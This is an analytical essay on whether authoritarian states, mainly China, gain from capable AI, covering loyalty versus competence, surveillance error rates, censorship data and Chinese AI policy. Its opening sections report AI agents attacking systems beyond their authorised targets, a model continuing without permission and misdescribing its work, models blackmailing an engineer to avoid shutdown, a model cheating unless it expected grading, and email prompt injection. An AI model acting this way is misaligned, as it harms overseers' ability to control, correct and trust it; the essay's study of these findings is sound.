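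OpenAI's models have not become steadily less obedient as they have improved. After some of its AI agents attacked Hugging Face's systems, the company built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would attack anything beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without its usual safeguards. OpenAI reported on releasing the more capable GPT-6 Astra that it never did. Astra stayed within limits more reliably than its predecessor, but was less likely to put full effort into work it seemed to have doubts about.

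Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* (2026) reports that GPT-6.1 Astra was more capable than its predecessor and more likely to finish a task. It was also more likely to continue without permission and to use outside tools when this could be unsafe, and it was less reliable in describing what it had done. OpenAI cancelled the release. Its head of safety systems said it was difficult to train an agent that pushes through obstacles but stays within its limits.

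A ruler would face this conflict between obedience and competence in any agent that works by itself. The persistence that helps an agent complete an investigation may also lead it to open files it was supposed to leave alone. The conflict is much weaker for a system that only answers questions or matches faces. A ruler could also accept a persistent agent and restrict its access.

### Whether obedience carries over to new situations

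Nobody can fully rehearse a coup, so to stay loyal in one, a model has to apply what it learned from other examples. Most research on how well this works comes from companies trying to make models ethical, but a state trying to make them loyal would face the same problem.

The most encouraging results come from Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), which studied fictional dilemmas where earlier models had sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Training a model on examples of good behaviour reduced its blackmail rate only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included the reasoning behind the behaviour, the rate fell to 3%, according to Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What*.

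Another set of training examples resembled the test less. In these, people asked an AI for advice on ethical problems, and the AI itself was in no danger. This set worked as well as one almost thirty times larger that imitated the test directly, so the model had learned something it could apply elsewhere and had not just memorised the right response to a blackmail scenario.

The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why* (2026) describes experiments in which Chloe Li and colleagues had models read documents explaining a set of values before training them on examples. Two identical models learned the same preferences about cheese, but one had read that these preferences came from pro-American values, and the other that they came from a concern for affordability. The first became more pro-American on policy questions, while the second came to favour accessible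 products even in unrelated fields such as art and fashion. A state could use the same approach for its own purposes.

The method worked with whichever values the researchers supplied, so it might also work with loyalty to a party. In the main experiment, it cut harmful behaviour by the Chinese model Qwen3-32B from 54% to 7% in scenarios where the model learned it was about to be shut down. Models given rules without the values behind them tended to reinterpret the rules to justify their actions. China's national standard consists largely of rules about forbidden content, and a developer can pass its tests without teaching a model the reasons for those rules.

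Li and colleagues did not test whether the effect survives reinforcement learning, the stage in which Astra's hidden gap appeared. In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, OpenAI reported that a similar kind of early training produced smaller improvements than in previous research. Its models were already well behaved, which left less room for improvement.

Another experiment shows that a model can apply what it learns in training to only a narrow range of situations. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* (2026) summarises a study by Qi and colleagues, who deliberately trained a version of Claude on flawed tasks that rewarded cheating. The model went on to cheat in other graded tasks. It still refused to help with a terrorist plot unless the researchers told it that it would be graded and made the grader visible.

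Qi's result is reassuring for Anthropic because the bad training did not corrupt everything else. It is less reassuring for a ruler who trains a model to be loyal and then tests it, because a model that behaves differently when it expects to be graded may pass every inspection and act otherwise once deployed. An earlier experiment by Owain Evans and colleagues found the opposite. They trained a model to write insecure code, and it became immoral in general, even naming Hitler as its favourite historical figure. Researchers can't yet reliably predict which trained behaviours will spread to other tasks.

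Lindsey, who leads research at Anthropic on how models work internally, was less optimistic than Kutasov and colleagues. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), he wrote that alignment training often carries over poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character had often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, since Kutasov and colleagues showed that well-chosen training can carry over in particular tests, while Lindsey described what usually happens. He also noted that the newest models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, which makes it harder to see why they behaved well.

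Built-in obedience is therefore most dependable for routine work that resembles the system's training. China can test a chatbot on thousands of political questions each month and correct the failures, but it can't test in the same way how a system would decide whom to obey during a coup.

If Li's findings hold for political loyalty, a personal dictator may find it harder than a party to make a model loyal. A party can give the model a large body of writing that explains why its rule is legitimate and applies the same principles to many situations. A dictator who wants the model to side with him against his own party has to teach it an exception to those principles, and he may not want his engineers to read the documents that explain the exception.

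## Does a police state gain from a more capable system?

A police force may use simple software because it fears more capable systems, or because it has found that they catch hardly any more opponents. The use of weak AI is therefore evidence of fear only in tasks where stronger AI would clearly have helped.

### The calibration dilemma

A system that looks for troublemakers gives each person or message a risk score, and the police have to decide how high a score should trigger action. If they set the cut-off low, they catch more opponents but also harass more harmless people, some of whom may become opponents as a result. If they set it high, they miss real threats. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the autocrat's calibration dilemma. They argue that China's government swings from one error to the other, which they call "threshold whiplash". It tightens controls around politically sensitive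 moments and abruptly loosens them after a backlash.

The main example is the end of China's Covid controls in December 2022. It is imperfect because the health codes were meant to find infections rather than dissidents, and the government also had medical and economic reasons to end the controls.

Their argument about rare events is more general. Suppose a system scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats, and judges 99% of each group correctly. It flags about ten threats and about 10,000 harmless people, so only about one alarm in 1,000 is real. In general, the share of alarms that are real is

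πs / [πs + (1 − π)f]

where π is the share of the population that poses a threat, s is the share of threats the system flags, and f is the share of harmless people it flags. Because π is only 0.00001 here, even a small f swamps the real alarms.

A more accurate system has a lower false-positive rate (f), so Anastasopoulos and Lian overstate their case when they write that no amount of processing power can change this arithmetic. At 99.9% accuracy, the same scan flags about 1,000 harmless people. At 99.999%, it flags about ten, so half of the alarms are real.

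With a better system, the choice of cut-off also involves less of a trade-off between missing threats and flagging harmless people. The table illustrates this, assuming that the scores of threats and of harmless people follow bell curves of equal width. Each system's accuracy is given at the cut-off where the two errors are equally common.

| Harmless people flagged | Threats caught at 90% accuracy | Threats caught at 99% accuracy | Threats caught at 99.9% accuracy |
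|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5.9 of 10 | 9.9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 1,000 | 3.0 of 10 | 9.4 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 100 | 1.2 of 10 | 8.2 of 10 | 9.9 of 10 |

Police who will accept only 100 false alarms catch about one threat in ten with the worst system and about eight in ten with the middle one. The dilemma remains, but it is much less severe. Real scores probably don't fit bell curves so neatly. A journalist or a defence lawyer may look very much like a protest organiser in the data, so the gain from a better system would be smaller than the table suggests. Accuracy may also have a limit, because some people decide to protest only on the day, and no record of their past could reveal that decision.

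How serious a burden 10,000 false alarms are depends on how often they come. If an officer needs an hour for each and works 1,800 hours a year, six officers can clear them in a year. If the system scans everyone daily and makes new mistakes each time, the six officers will never catch up.

An AI agent could do this second check instead. If it also judged 99% of cases correctly, and its mistakes were independent of the first system's, it would cut the 10,000 false alarms to 100 and keep nearly all the real alarms. But an agent that read the same misleading records would tend to repeat the first system's mistakes.

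### What better judgement cannot fix

Anastasopoulos and Lian are more convincing about how people respond to surveillance. Once the police rely on a signal, such as a keyword or a route through the city, people learn to stop sending it. They leave their phones at home or move from public posts to private chats. In November 2022, Chinese protesters held up blank sheets of paper, with no forbidden words for a censor to find.

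A more capable system may work out a new code sooner, but it can't read a conversation between people who met in a park without their phones. If four of ten threats leave no trace in the data, even a perfect system will find only six.

Officials also distort the data. According to Anastasopoulos and Lian, local officials may suppress alerts when Beijing demands stability and inflate them when it demands vigilance. A better model could detect odd figures, but it would still need accurate ones from another source to correct them.

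A ruler may also get much of what he wants from a system's reputation. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that people who believe an all-seeing AI might be watching will censor themselves, even if the state could never monitor them all. They call this the "panopticon bluff", after a prison design in which inmates can't tell when a guard is watching. A cheap system can therefore deter people as well as an excellent one, as long as it doesn't fail in public.

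### The digital dictator's dilemma

People who censor themselves also deprive the state of information. The political scientist Eddie Yang calls this the "digital dictator's dilemma" in an abstract that appears in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023). A censorship model learns from examples of what people write, so the more harshly a state punishes dissent, the less dissent people write and the fewer examples the model has.

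Self-censorship is common in China. In a survey for *How We Express Ourselves Freely* (2022), 90.4% of 523 social media users admitted to it, for reasons ranging from avoiding deletion to avoiding a police summons. Official censorship also changes what models learn. In *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias*, Yang and Roberts (2021) trained language software on Baidu Baike, a Chinese online encyclopedia, and on the uncensored Chinese Wikipedia. The two versions associated very different adjectives with subjects such as democracy and collective action.

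Farrell (2023), in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be*, recounts how Yang tested the dilemma using 10 million posts from the Chinese social media platform Weibo and a Chinese company's model for scoring political sensitivity. AI became less accurate at censorship as earlier censorship and repression increased. The loss was larger in political crises, when censors most need help because people say things they had previously kept to themselves. Neither Yang's abstract nor Farrell's account gives the size of the loss, and a censor could tolerate a small one.

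Yang found that more data of the same kind hardly helped. If people are too frightened to use a slogan, ten times as many censored posts will still contain no examples of it. Adding uncensored posts on similar subjects by Chinese speakers on Twitter made the model significantly more accurate. Yang's *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI* concludes that better algorithms, more computing power and more data are not enough to solve the problem.

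The Twitter result suggests one way a more capable model might still help. A general language model trained on a great deal of uncensored text already contains some of the information Yang had to add. The experiment Farrell describes used a program for scoring posts, so it doesn't show how well such a model would do. If a general model did better, a security ministry would have another reason to keep a version without political training.

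Foreign text has limits, though, because the puns and coded phrases on Chinese platforms often look nothing like political argument on Western ones, as the Hong Kong democracy activist Nathan Law (2026) points out in *China's AI-Empowered Censorship*. He advises Chinese people who post abroad to write plainly so that censors can't collect their codes. He also explains that platforms still employ human censors to decide the ambiguous cases after AI has scanned everything.

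A reader of Farrell's article raised a different objection, that the Communist Party may not need social media to learn what people think, because it has ruled since 1949 with the help of local officials' reports and informants who listen to their neighbours. If so, better AI censorship would be useful to the party but not essential, and its leaders could accept the weaknesses Yang found.

### Facial recognition and later protests

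The best evidence that police gain from AI is about facial recognition rather than systems that process text. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) matched 9,267 episodes of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020 with purchases of facial-recognition AI by local police and other security agencies. They compared each prefecture (an area smaller than a province) with itself over time and controlled for nationwide changes. When unrest rose by one standard deviation, purchases rose by about 0.20 standard deviations in the next quarter.

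A booming city might have more protests and also buy more technology, even if neither caused the other. Beraja and colleagues therefore looked at unrest that depended on the weather. A thunderstorm can affect whether a protest takes place but is unlikely to affect police software purchases three months later in any other way. They used a statistical procedure to select the best predictors of local unrest from 18 weather measures and their combinations, taking into account whether unrest was also happening elsewhere in China that day. The predicted unrest raised purchases by 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations. This estimate changed little after allowing for local economic output and government revenue, which weather might also affect.

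The study found that weather that usually brings unrest brought less of it where the police already had more AI. Comparing protest levels directly would not have shown whether the AI worked, because police buy more of it where they have had trouble. An increase of one standard deviation in police AI cut the effect of such weather on unrest by about a quarter, and a similar increase in both AI and high-resolution cameras cut it by about half. Cameras alone did not reduce unrest, and neither did AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools.

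The size of this effect is uncertain. In the version with the most controls, the 95% confidence interval for the interaction implies a reduction of between about 2% and 54%. The weather was random, but the police chose where to buy AI, so prefectures with more of it may have differed in ways that Beraja and colleagues did not detect. They also caution that China does not owe its political stability mainly to AI.

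The suppliers benefited as well. Two years after a company won its first security contract from a prefecture with above-median unrest, it had produced about ten more software products (48.6%) than it otherwise would have, including some for commercial customers. Such a contract also tripled a company's chance of starting to export. Repression can therefore help create better systems that a government can later buy, although the number of products does not measure their quality.

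These results contradict the calibration dilemma less than they seem to. Beraja and colleagues counted how much AI the police bought, not how capable it was, so their study shows that police gain from having facial recognition but not how much they gain from a better version. The police could also use the technology to recognise people, a task Anastasopoulos and Lian think AI does well. Police forces still needed officers to make arrests, but the technology reduced some of the need for them, since a year after buying AI, forces hired fewer people and gave more of the new jobs to desk staff.

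The buyers were local agencies that wanted fewer protests. Their eagerness is weak evidence of what national leaders would allow near themselves.

### Repression with simple software

A state can repress large numbers of people without accurate AI. *From Democracies to Autocracies* compares six systems from original idea to current use: licence-plate cameras in the United States, facial-recognition vans in Britain, a welfare-fraud model in Amsterdam, Israel's Lavender system for choosing military targets, the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP) in Xinjiang, and the Sfera payment system in the Moscow metro. The features that helped governments abuse their power, such as merged databases and weak oversight, appeared in both democracies and autocracies.

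The most telling case is China's Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), which combines medical, location, utility and communications data on Uyghurs with images from advanced cameras. Officials had data for a more sophisticated system, but investigators found that they used simple rules rather than machine-learning predictions to decide whom to detain.

The authorities in Xinjiang may not have needed a more capable system. They were detaining Uyghurs en masse and, as in Egorov and Sonin's model, a regime that loses little by detaining harmless people gains little from a system with better judgement. Their use of crude software therefore looks more like a result of indifference to innocent people than of fear of AI.

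A government may also keep a poor system because nobody has shown that it is poor. Amsterdam shut down its welfare-fraud model after audits for bias, and officials cited test results showing it did worse than the existing method. The authorities in Xinjiang have not published results from the IJOP's pilot. An autocracy that also hides such results from its own officials could keep using bad software for years.

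The comparison covers only six systems, which the researchers chose partly because enough public information existed about them. They looked for features that enable repression and left those that restrain it for later work. They did not compare a weak and a strong version of the same system. Their findings show that simple software can be enough for mass repression but do not rule out that a better system would help a police state.

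### Where extra capability pays

Better accuracy helps police identify people they already know. Suppose cameras compare a million passers-by a day with 10,000 wanted faces, or ten billion comparisons. If the software wrongly matches one pair in a million, it produces 10,000 false matches a day, while software ten times as accurate produces 1,000. An officer can often check a match by asking for an identity card, so the police soon learn which system is better. By 2022 the Moscow police had used Sfera to identify and detain 141 people for taking part in protests, and former protesters reported arrests before major holidays.

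Identifying people on camera requires accuracy at that one task rather than general capability. Even perfect recognition does not guarantee obedience, as Iran found with its dress-code cameras.

General capability is more useful for filtering text. Simple software can block a phrase once officials know it is sensitive. In September 2025 microphones caught Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin discussing organ transplants and long life, and Law describes a WeChat user whose joke about immortality never reached his colleague. A more capable model could recognise the same joke even if it didn't use the word "immortality", and it would wrongly block fewer harmless posts.

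The savings could be large if such a model replaced human censors. Law cites a Taiwanese estimate that China spent 1,331.7 billion yuan on domestic "stability maintenance" in 2019, more than its official military budget of 1,189.9 billion. Censorship is only part of that sum, and Law says it is unclear whether AI has reduced the total. Yang's results suggest that past data is least useful in a crisis, which is when censors most need help.

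Predicting which unknown people will become dissidents is the least promising use of a more capable system. The police get little feedback because they never learn whether someone they detained would have caused trouble. They could run two systems on the same files and still not know which made better predictions. Extra capability is more likely to help after people have been flagged, when an AI agent can read thousands of files and discard the obvious mistakes.

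Summarising reports for leaders is different because every step depends on general judgement. The system has to decide what matters in thousands of documents, notice contradictions and recognise when an official is hiding something. None of the experiments above tested this, but a weak model would probably miss much of it.

How many protests a system can detect also depends on which records it can read. Suppose local officials conceal a third of all protests. A system that reads only their reports will miss that third, however intelligent it is. If it can also read hospital records that miss a third of protests, independently of which ones officials conceal, it could reduce the share of hidden protests to one in nine. But it would need to be capable enough to recognise that a vague police report and a list of injured patients describe the same event.

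A ruler who keeps using a weak system to predict dissent may be giving up a great deal. If he could afford a better system and trusted its supplier, poor value for money would be a much less convincing explanation for his choice than it would be if his police didn't try to predict dissent.

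## What authoritarian states now deploy, restrict and forbid

Chinese local governments began using DeepSeek's R1 model within weeks of its release in January 2025, although it was one of the most capable models a Chinese company had produced. The table lists the main restrictions Beijing has placed on AI since then, except the content rules for public chatbots. It also includes an assistant that the state news agency, Xinhua, built to draw on only a limited set of sources.

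| Date | Measure | What it limits | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Guidance on language models in government | Autonomy, access to secrets, and which offices may build models | Accuracy, secrecy and avoiding waste |
| November 2025 (reported) | Order that state-funded data centres use Chinese AI chips | Foreign supply | Self-sufficiency, according to press reports |
| March 2026 | Notices about OpenClaw to agencies and state firms | Access | Security |
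| May 2026 | National policy on AI agents | Autonomy and access | Safety and controllability |
| June 2026 | Xinhua's assistant on Xi Jinping's thought | The texts the system draws on | Accurate quotation and trustworthy news |
| July 2026 | Warning about Anthropic's Claude Code | Access by a foreign supplier | Software that sends users' data abroad |

None of these measures sets a limit on how capable a system may be, though the chip order and Xinhua's closed library could each make a system worse.

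### DeepSeek in local offices

*PRC Deploys DeepSeek Across Local Governments* (Thome, 2025) cites a Chinese think tank as reporting that 72 provincial and city governments had fully deployed DeepSeek by early March 2025. In Shenzhen, Longgang district connected the model to the systems of more than 20,000 civil servants, and Futian district introduced 70 "AI employees", according to Shenzhen Government Online. The city of Guiyang used DeepSeek for a chatbot, a complaints hotline and emergency dispatch. Beijing's city government presented its version as an "AI civil servant" that helps businesses register and file forms.

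Some local leaders wanted to use the model for more than paperwork. In Zhengzhou, where officials had turned bank depositors' health codes red in 2022, the city's party chief urged senior officials to use models such as DeepSeek for analysis and decisions (Dang, 2025).

Counts like these probably exaggerate how much officials relied on the model. A local government gains prestige by announcing a fashionable technology early, whether or not its staff use it. In its national guidance of October 2025, Beijing told departments to avoid "forced or ineffective usage" and systems that nobody manages after installation, which suggests it had seen some of both. Thome found that the early uses were mostly services for residents and businesses, where a mistake would embarrass a city but hardly endanger the party.

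Thome also identifies a shortage of computing power and energy as an obstacle to wider use. China announced more than 500 new data centres in the two years after it adopted a national computing plan in February 2022, and builders had finished at least 150 by the end of 2024, but many stood unused. A county office could therefore lack computing power while a data centre in the next province stood half empty. This explains some of the gaps in deployment even if officials did not fear the model.

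### Human review in the national guidance

In October 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China issued guidance that AI models in government should have a "supportive" role. One of its 13 suggested uses is a law enforcement assistant that would find clues, write case reports and recommend how to handle each case. An official would still make the decision, so the guidance limits the assistant's autonomy.

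The guidance calls for departments to strictly enforce content review in services for the public, but it does not require a person to check everything a model writes. Departments can choose among manual review, automatic filters, comparing the answers of several models, and other measures, according to the task and the technology they have.

Insisting on human review can also make results worse. Staff on a public hotline in the north-eastern province of Liaoning used to choose the right department for complicated complaints about 85% of the time. With DeepSeek, accuracy rose to more than 95%, the hotline's head of technology told China Daily (2025).

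As an illustration, suppose an official checks every decision of a system that is right in a share *a* of cases. He corrects a share *c* of its mistakes, but he also wrongly changes a share *d* of its correct decisions. His checking improves the results only if

d < c(1 − a)/a

Suppose an official reviews a system's decisions and catches half its mistakes. If the system is right 85% of the time, his review improves the results only if he spoils less than 8.8% of its correct decisions. That threshold falls to 2.6% when the system is right 95% of the time, and to 0.5% at 99%. A tired clerk could easily spoil more than that. As systems improve, a state may therefore give up more competence by insisting on human decisions. Officials who notice that their corrections usually make things worse will probably start approving whatever the system suggests, and the limit on its autonomy will then have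 no practical effect.

Human approval would also not have protected the depositors in Zhengzhou, because the people in charge gave the order themselves. The guidance requires departments to keep logs and audit them regularly, which would do more to expose that kind of abuse, provided the auditors do not work for the officials involved.

The guidance separately limits AI's access to secrets. Departments must keep classified information out of unclassified models and install "guardrails" to stop staff typing it in. Almost any government would want such a rule, so it is poor evidence of a special fear of AI. The guidance also allows AI in classified systems, where its use should advance "steadily" under the direction of the authority in charge of state secrets.

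Other parts of the guidance push offices towards more capable AI. It tells them to keep updating their systems' underlying models and encourages experiments with AI agents and robots. For routine work such as answering questions, they should buy registered products already proven on the market. For specialised work, including law enforcement, they may train models on expert knowledge and their own data, which suggests that Beijing does not want to limit law enforcers to weak AI.

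The guidance warns against "blind pursuit of technological leadership" in a list of ways to waste money, alongside redundant construction and repeated requests for the same data. This suggests a concern about spending rather than a preference for mediocre systems.

Counties must share the models and computers of the government above them. The stated aims are to avoid waste and the security risks of a fragmented system. The rule restricts local control, but a poor county will probably get a better model than it could have afforded. Sharing also helps with the shortage of computing power, because many offices can use the same provincial machines.

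### OpenClaw at the office

In March 2026, government agencies and state firms received notices about the AI agent OpenClaw. Some notices forbade certain employees to install it, while others required only prior approval, according to The Straits Times. Several offices told staff who had already installed it to inform their superiors, who would check the software and perhaps remove it. One person said the ban extended to the families of military personnel.

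At about the same time, the Futian district government launched its own version of OpenClaw for official work. China Daily's *AI assists smart governance in Futian* (2026) describes an agent that can divide a complex task into steps and make decisions along the way. When someone applies to change a health permit, the agent downloads and reviews seven types of document and gives staff an opinion within minutes, a check that used to take up to a full working day. Staff also used to spend up to a month sorting public complaints and tracing their causes, which the agent now does after a single command. These figures come from people with an interest in the project, so the savings may be smaller, but the decision to use the agent is still informative.

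Longgang announced free help installing OpenClaw, and a high-tech district in the eastern city of Wuxi drafted a policy offering up to 5 million yuan (about $727,000) per project. Tencent, Alibaba and other Chinese companies released their own versions of OpenClaw.

Ordinary cybersecurity concerns best explain this combination. OpenClaw needs access to private data, communicates with the outside world and reads material that strangers may have written. Someone could hide an instruction in an email and make the agent send files out of the office. The risk is greatest when an employee privately installs the software on a machine that also holds a bank's records. Futian's agent runs inside a government network with existing security controls, so the district could accept a similar level of capability with less risk.

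Fear of foreign spying probably played some part, since the agent could send data abroad. Industrial policy does not explain the notices, because local governments were paying companies to build on OpenClaw at the same time. A chip shortage does not explain them either, since it would be a reason to ration the agent everywhere, including in Futian.

Bloomberg, in an article carried by The Straits Times, suggested that Beijing was also concerned about losing control of a potentially ground-breaking technology. It compared this with the party's earlier campaign against internet companies such as Alibaba, which had gathered so much data that officials saw them as a threat. If so, officials fear whoever controls the agents. This is Bloomberg's interpretation, though, and the notices themselves cited security.

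The stricter treatment of banks and military families has several possible explanations. A leak from either would be damaging, but they are also close to the state's money and its armed forces, where a ruler would worry most about disloyalty. The inclusion of relatives makes leaks the likelier concern, because an AI agent on an officer's wife's phone might reveal where troops are but cannot command them.

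If agencies later approve the software, that would suggest the government was worried about security, since it would probably allow an agent once engineers had isolated it from sensitive files. A government that feared capable agents themselves would probably keep refusing, even if its own staff had built and tested the software.

### Which decisions an agent may make

Two months later, on 8 May 2026, China's internet regulator, planning agency and industry ministry jointly issued general guidelines for AI agents, as reported in Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026). The guidelines divide decisions into those only the user may make, those that need the user's authorisation and those an agent may make by itself. Users must always be able to know what an agent is doing and have the final say.

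Under the Chinese policy translated in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, developers should build rules into agents and make the agents' actions traceable in important settings. In sensitive sectors, regulators will decide which uses are allowed and can require registration, testing and product recalls. In office work and entertainment, developers will mostly assess their own products.

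The document also proposes studying a registration platform that would give agents digital identities and record their developers and capabilities. Such a platform could make it easier to tell which ministry's agent had opened a file, which would help central authorities supervise officials as well as agents.

But the rule that users have the final say protects Beijing less than it seems to. In a police station, the user is presumably a police officer. An agent that does only what he authorises will obey him even if he is working against the leadership, unless a superior has limited what he can authorise.

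The guidelines restrict autonomy and access while promoting capability. They call for better general-purpose models, longer memory, stronger planning and cooperation between agents. Geopolitechs describes China's approach as "deploy first, govern along the way". It adds that many Chinese experts think American fears of runaway agents are exaggerated, because people can limit an agent's computing power, spending and permissions, or shut it down.

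These experts are making much the same bet as a ruler who hires the best general but limits his weapons. Their argument is stronger for an agent that handles permits than for one that must defend a computer network against an attack, because limits on the defending agent's permissions and speed could make it useless. The guidelines do not settle how much autonomy such an agent should have.

### Claude Code and the alternatives

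China's clearest restriction on a foreign AI tool concerns Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic does not allow people in China to use it, but many do so through intermediaries. The restriction came after users found in 2026 that the company had added code to identify them. On 8 July that year, China's National Vulnerability Database, which the industry ministry oversees, warned of a "security backdoor" that could send users' locations and identifying details to Anthropic without their consent.

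CBS News' *China warns of "security backdoor" in Anthropic AI coding tool* reports that Thariq Shihipar, an Anthropic engineer, had already said the code was an experiment against unauthorised resellers and distillation (training a model on another model's answers), and that Anthropic was removing it. In both accounts, the software identified Chinese users. They differ mainly on whether this was spying or a company enforcing its rules.

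China's official warning about Claude Code told users of versions 2.1.91 to 2.1.196 to uninstall them or upgrade to a version without the tracking code, according to Global Times' *China issues warning over backdoor security risks in Anthropic's AI coding tool*. The warning also recommended tighter control of the connections that coding tools make from important business networks. Since users could keep Claude Code by upgrading, the government was probably objecting to the tracking code rather than to the tool's capability.

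Alibaba went further and banned its employees from using Claude Code at work, according to a Reuters source cited in AsiaOne's *Alibaba to ban employees from using Anthropic's coding tool, source says* (2026). The company had its own reasons, since Anthropic had accused it of distilling Claude and it sells a competing product, Qoder. *China's coding tools gain as Claude Code is flagged* (Stan, 2026) names four Chinese tools that stood to benefit, Qoder and products from ByteDance, Tencent and Zhipu. This benefit is compatible with industrial policy but does not demonstrate it, because any warning about a foreign product helps its local competitors.

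Not all Chinese companies followed Alibaba. In ChinAI's *Claude Code's Future in China?* (2026), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding quotes the writer Afra Wang, who met a few dozen AI developers in Shanghai and Hangzhou in January 2026 and found that none of them used Chinese coding tools. A market report later put Qoder's share of the Chinese market at 47.6%, but Ding suspects that it counts the tools companies provide rather than the ones programmers use. He reads the permission to upgrade as a sign that the authorities knew developers would be reluctant to give up Claude Code.

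If Chinese programmers prefer Claude Code because it is better, an office that switches to a domestic tool gives up some competence for protection from a foreign supplier. This resembles the loyalty-competence trade-off, except that the suspicion falls mainly on Anthropic, which had put tracking code into its product, rather than on the model.

The security ministry has also complained about AI that is worse than its users think. In June 2026 it warned about "relay platforms", which resell access to Chinese and foreign models. Some of them secretly replace an expensive model with a cheaper one, which could mislead decision-makers, according to Global Times' *China's top state security authority warns of privacy and data risks*. The ministry's other complaints were about stolen data and malicious code.

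### Chinese chips in state-funded data centres

China has ordered data centres that receive state money to use only Chinese AI chips, according to a Reuters report that investingLive (2025) summarises. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel orders for them, while officials would decide case by case on projects further along. Earlier, in September 2025, the internet regulator told ByteDance, Alibaba and other companies to stop testing and ordering one of Nvidia's chips. Bloomberg's *China Tells Tech Cos to Stop Buying Nvidia AI Chips* reports that several had planned to buy tens of thousands.

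Turning away Nvidia's chips worsens China's chip shortage at first, so the shortage cannot be the reason for the policy. Industrial policy is a large part of the explanation, because the government hopes that guaranteed customers will help Huawei and other Chinese manufacturers improve. Security is another part, because Washington has repeatedly restricted what Nvidia may sell, and a state that depends on Nvidia's chips could lose its supply in a crisis.

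This order is the closest Beijing has come to deliberately accepting less capable AI. If a data centre has less computing power, the government offices that use it may have to run smaller models or wait longer for answers. But the order applies equally to an irrigation forecast and a police database, whereas a ruler afraid of capable AI would have more reason to limit the police database. The loss of capability should also shrink as Chinese chips improve, which Beijing plainly wants.

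We therefore cannot infer how much AI China's leaders want by looking at the systems government offices run. An office may use a modest model because the US blocked the export of a chip, because China blocked its import, or because the province has not yet connected the office to its data centre.

### An assistant with a closed library

Xinhua instead controls the sources its AI system uses. On 26 June 2026 it launched Xinhua Yudian, an assistant for studying, researching and spreading Xi's political thought. Its subsidiary Xinhuanet had told the Shanghai stock exchange that it would invest more than 1.1 billion yuan in the project, according to Malay Mail's *China turns to AI to spread Xi Jinping ideology* (2026). The assistant uses what the company calls a "pure and clean" collection of texts.

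Officials can use the product to check that they have quoted Xi correctly. A closed library suits this task because a general model might invent a convincing quotation, and the official who copied it into a speech would have to answer for it. Xinhua (2026) says the product also offers news, checks information, analyses issues and drafts articles, and that it combines the agency's own data with "cutting-edge" models.

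The limit is therefore on the system's sources, and Xinhua seems to want the most capable model it can get to work with them. The purpose is to spread the party's message accurately, and neither cybersecurity nor foreign spying explains the choice very well. Xuexi Qiangguo, a study app that China launched in 2019, had the same purpose and was for a time the most popular app in Apple's Chinese store.

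A closed library makes the assistant less useful for understanding a problem. It can summarise what Xi has said about youth unemployment, for example, but it will probably be a poor source on whether his policies have reduced it. This would matter little if officials used the assistant to look things up and used other systems for analysis. But if their superiors expected them to rely on it for analysis too, the state would be making its own officials less well informed.

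### What Chinese officials say they fear

At the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, Xi Jinping called for AI that is "secure and controllable" and always under human control (Xinhua, *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance*, 2026). He also encouraged open-source development and objected to governments stretching the idea of national security too far in AI, a complaint Chinese officials often direct at Washington.

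The day before, the Chinese company Moonshot had released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that soon overtook Anthropic's Fable 5 in a ranking of how well models design web pages and similar software. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) quotes Xi telling the conference to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source". In the same speech, he warned that AI was advancing at a "staggering speed" and called for monitoring and emergency-response systems.

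Xi encouraged open-source AI models, which a government cannot easily recall once people have downloaded them. A leader who worried mainly about capable AI in the wrong hands would probably keep the best models in a few supervised data centres. Xi may have thought the gains in influence and innovation were worth the risk, or that China could tighten the rules later.

Chinese party officials appear less comfortable with this in private. IANS (2026) summarises a New York Times report that officials increasingly fear advanced AI could weaken the party's control over information and help hackers, terrorists or people trying to make biological weapons. They also worry about "data poisoning", or material planted in training data to make a chatbot give anti-government answers. The government has met leading Chinese companies to discuss restricting foreigners' access to their best models, and in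 April it blocked the acquisition of a Singapore-based AI company.

Those last two steps suggest that Beijing regards capable models as an asset that others might take. The fear about information is closer to the concern Woo reported in December 2025, that chatbots' answers could lead people to question party rule. Both fears are about what citizens might read or do, which gives Beijing a reason to censor a public chatbot but not to give its own analysts a weaker model.

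In September 2026 the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, made what the Financial Times called its first public statement on AI. The minister, Chen Yixin, wrote that hostile forces were using AI to spread political rumours cheaply, and that some countries could now find weaknesses in computer systems and carry out sophisticated attacks. He also warned of foreign intelligence agencies collecting data with AI and Chinese users giving sensitive information to foreign products. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reports these warnings.

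Chen wanted closer supervision and security reviews, but also more research on chips and software. In a passage translated by Cowhig (2026) in *2026*, Chen calls innovation the primary driving force of AI policy and security its baseline. The ministry did not ask Chinese companies to slow down, although Anthropic's chief executive had called for a slower pace that weekend (Antena 3, *„Amenință direct securitatea noastră”. Agenția de spionaj a Chinei avertizează despre riscurile*, a Romanian summary of the Financial Times report).

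Chen blames only people, most of them foreign, but this is weak evidence of what the leadership fears. A security minister has good reason to blame foreign enemies in public, and is unlikely to announce that his superiors distrust their own systems or the officials who run them.

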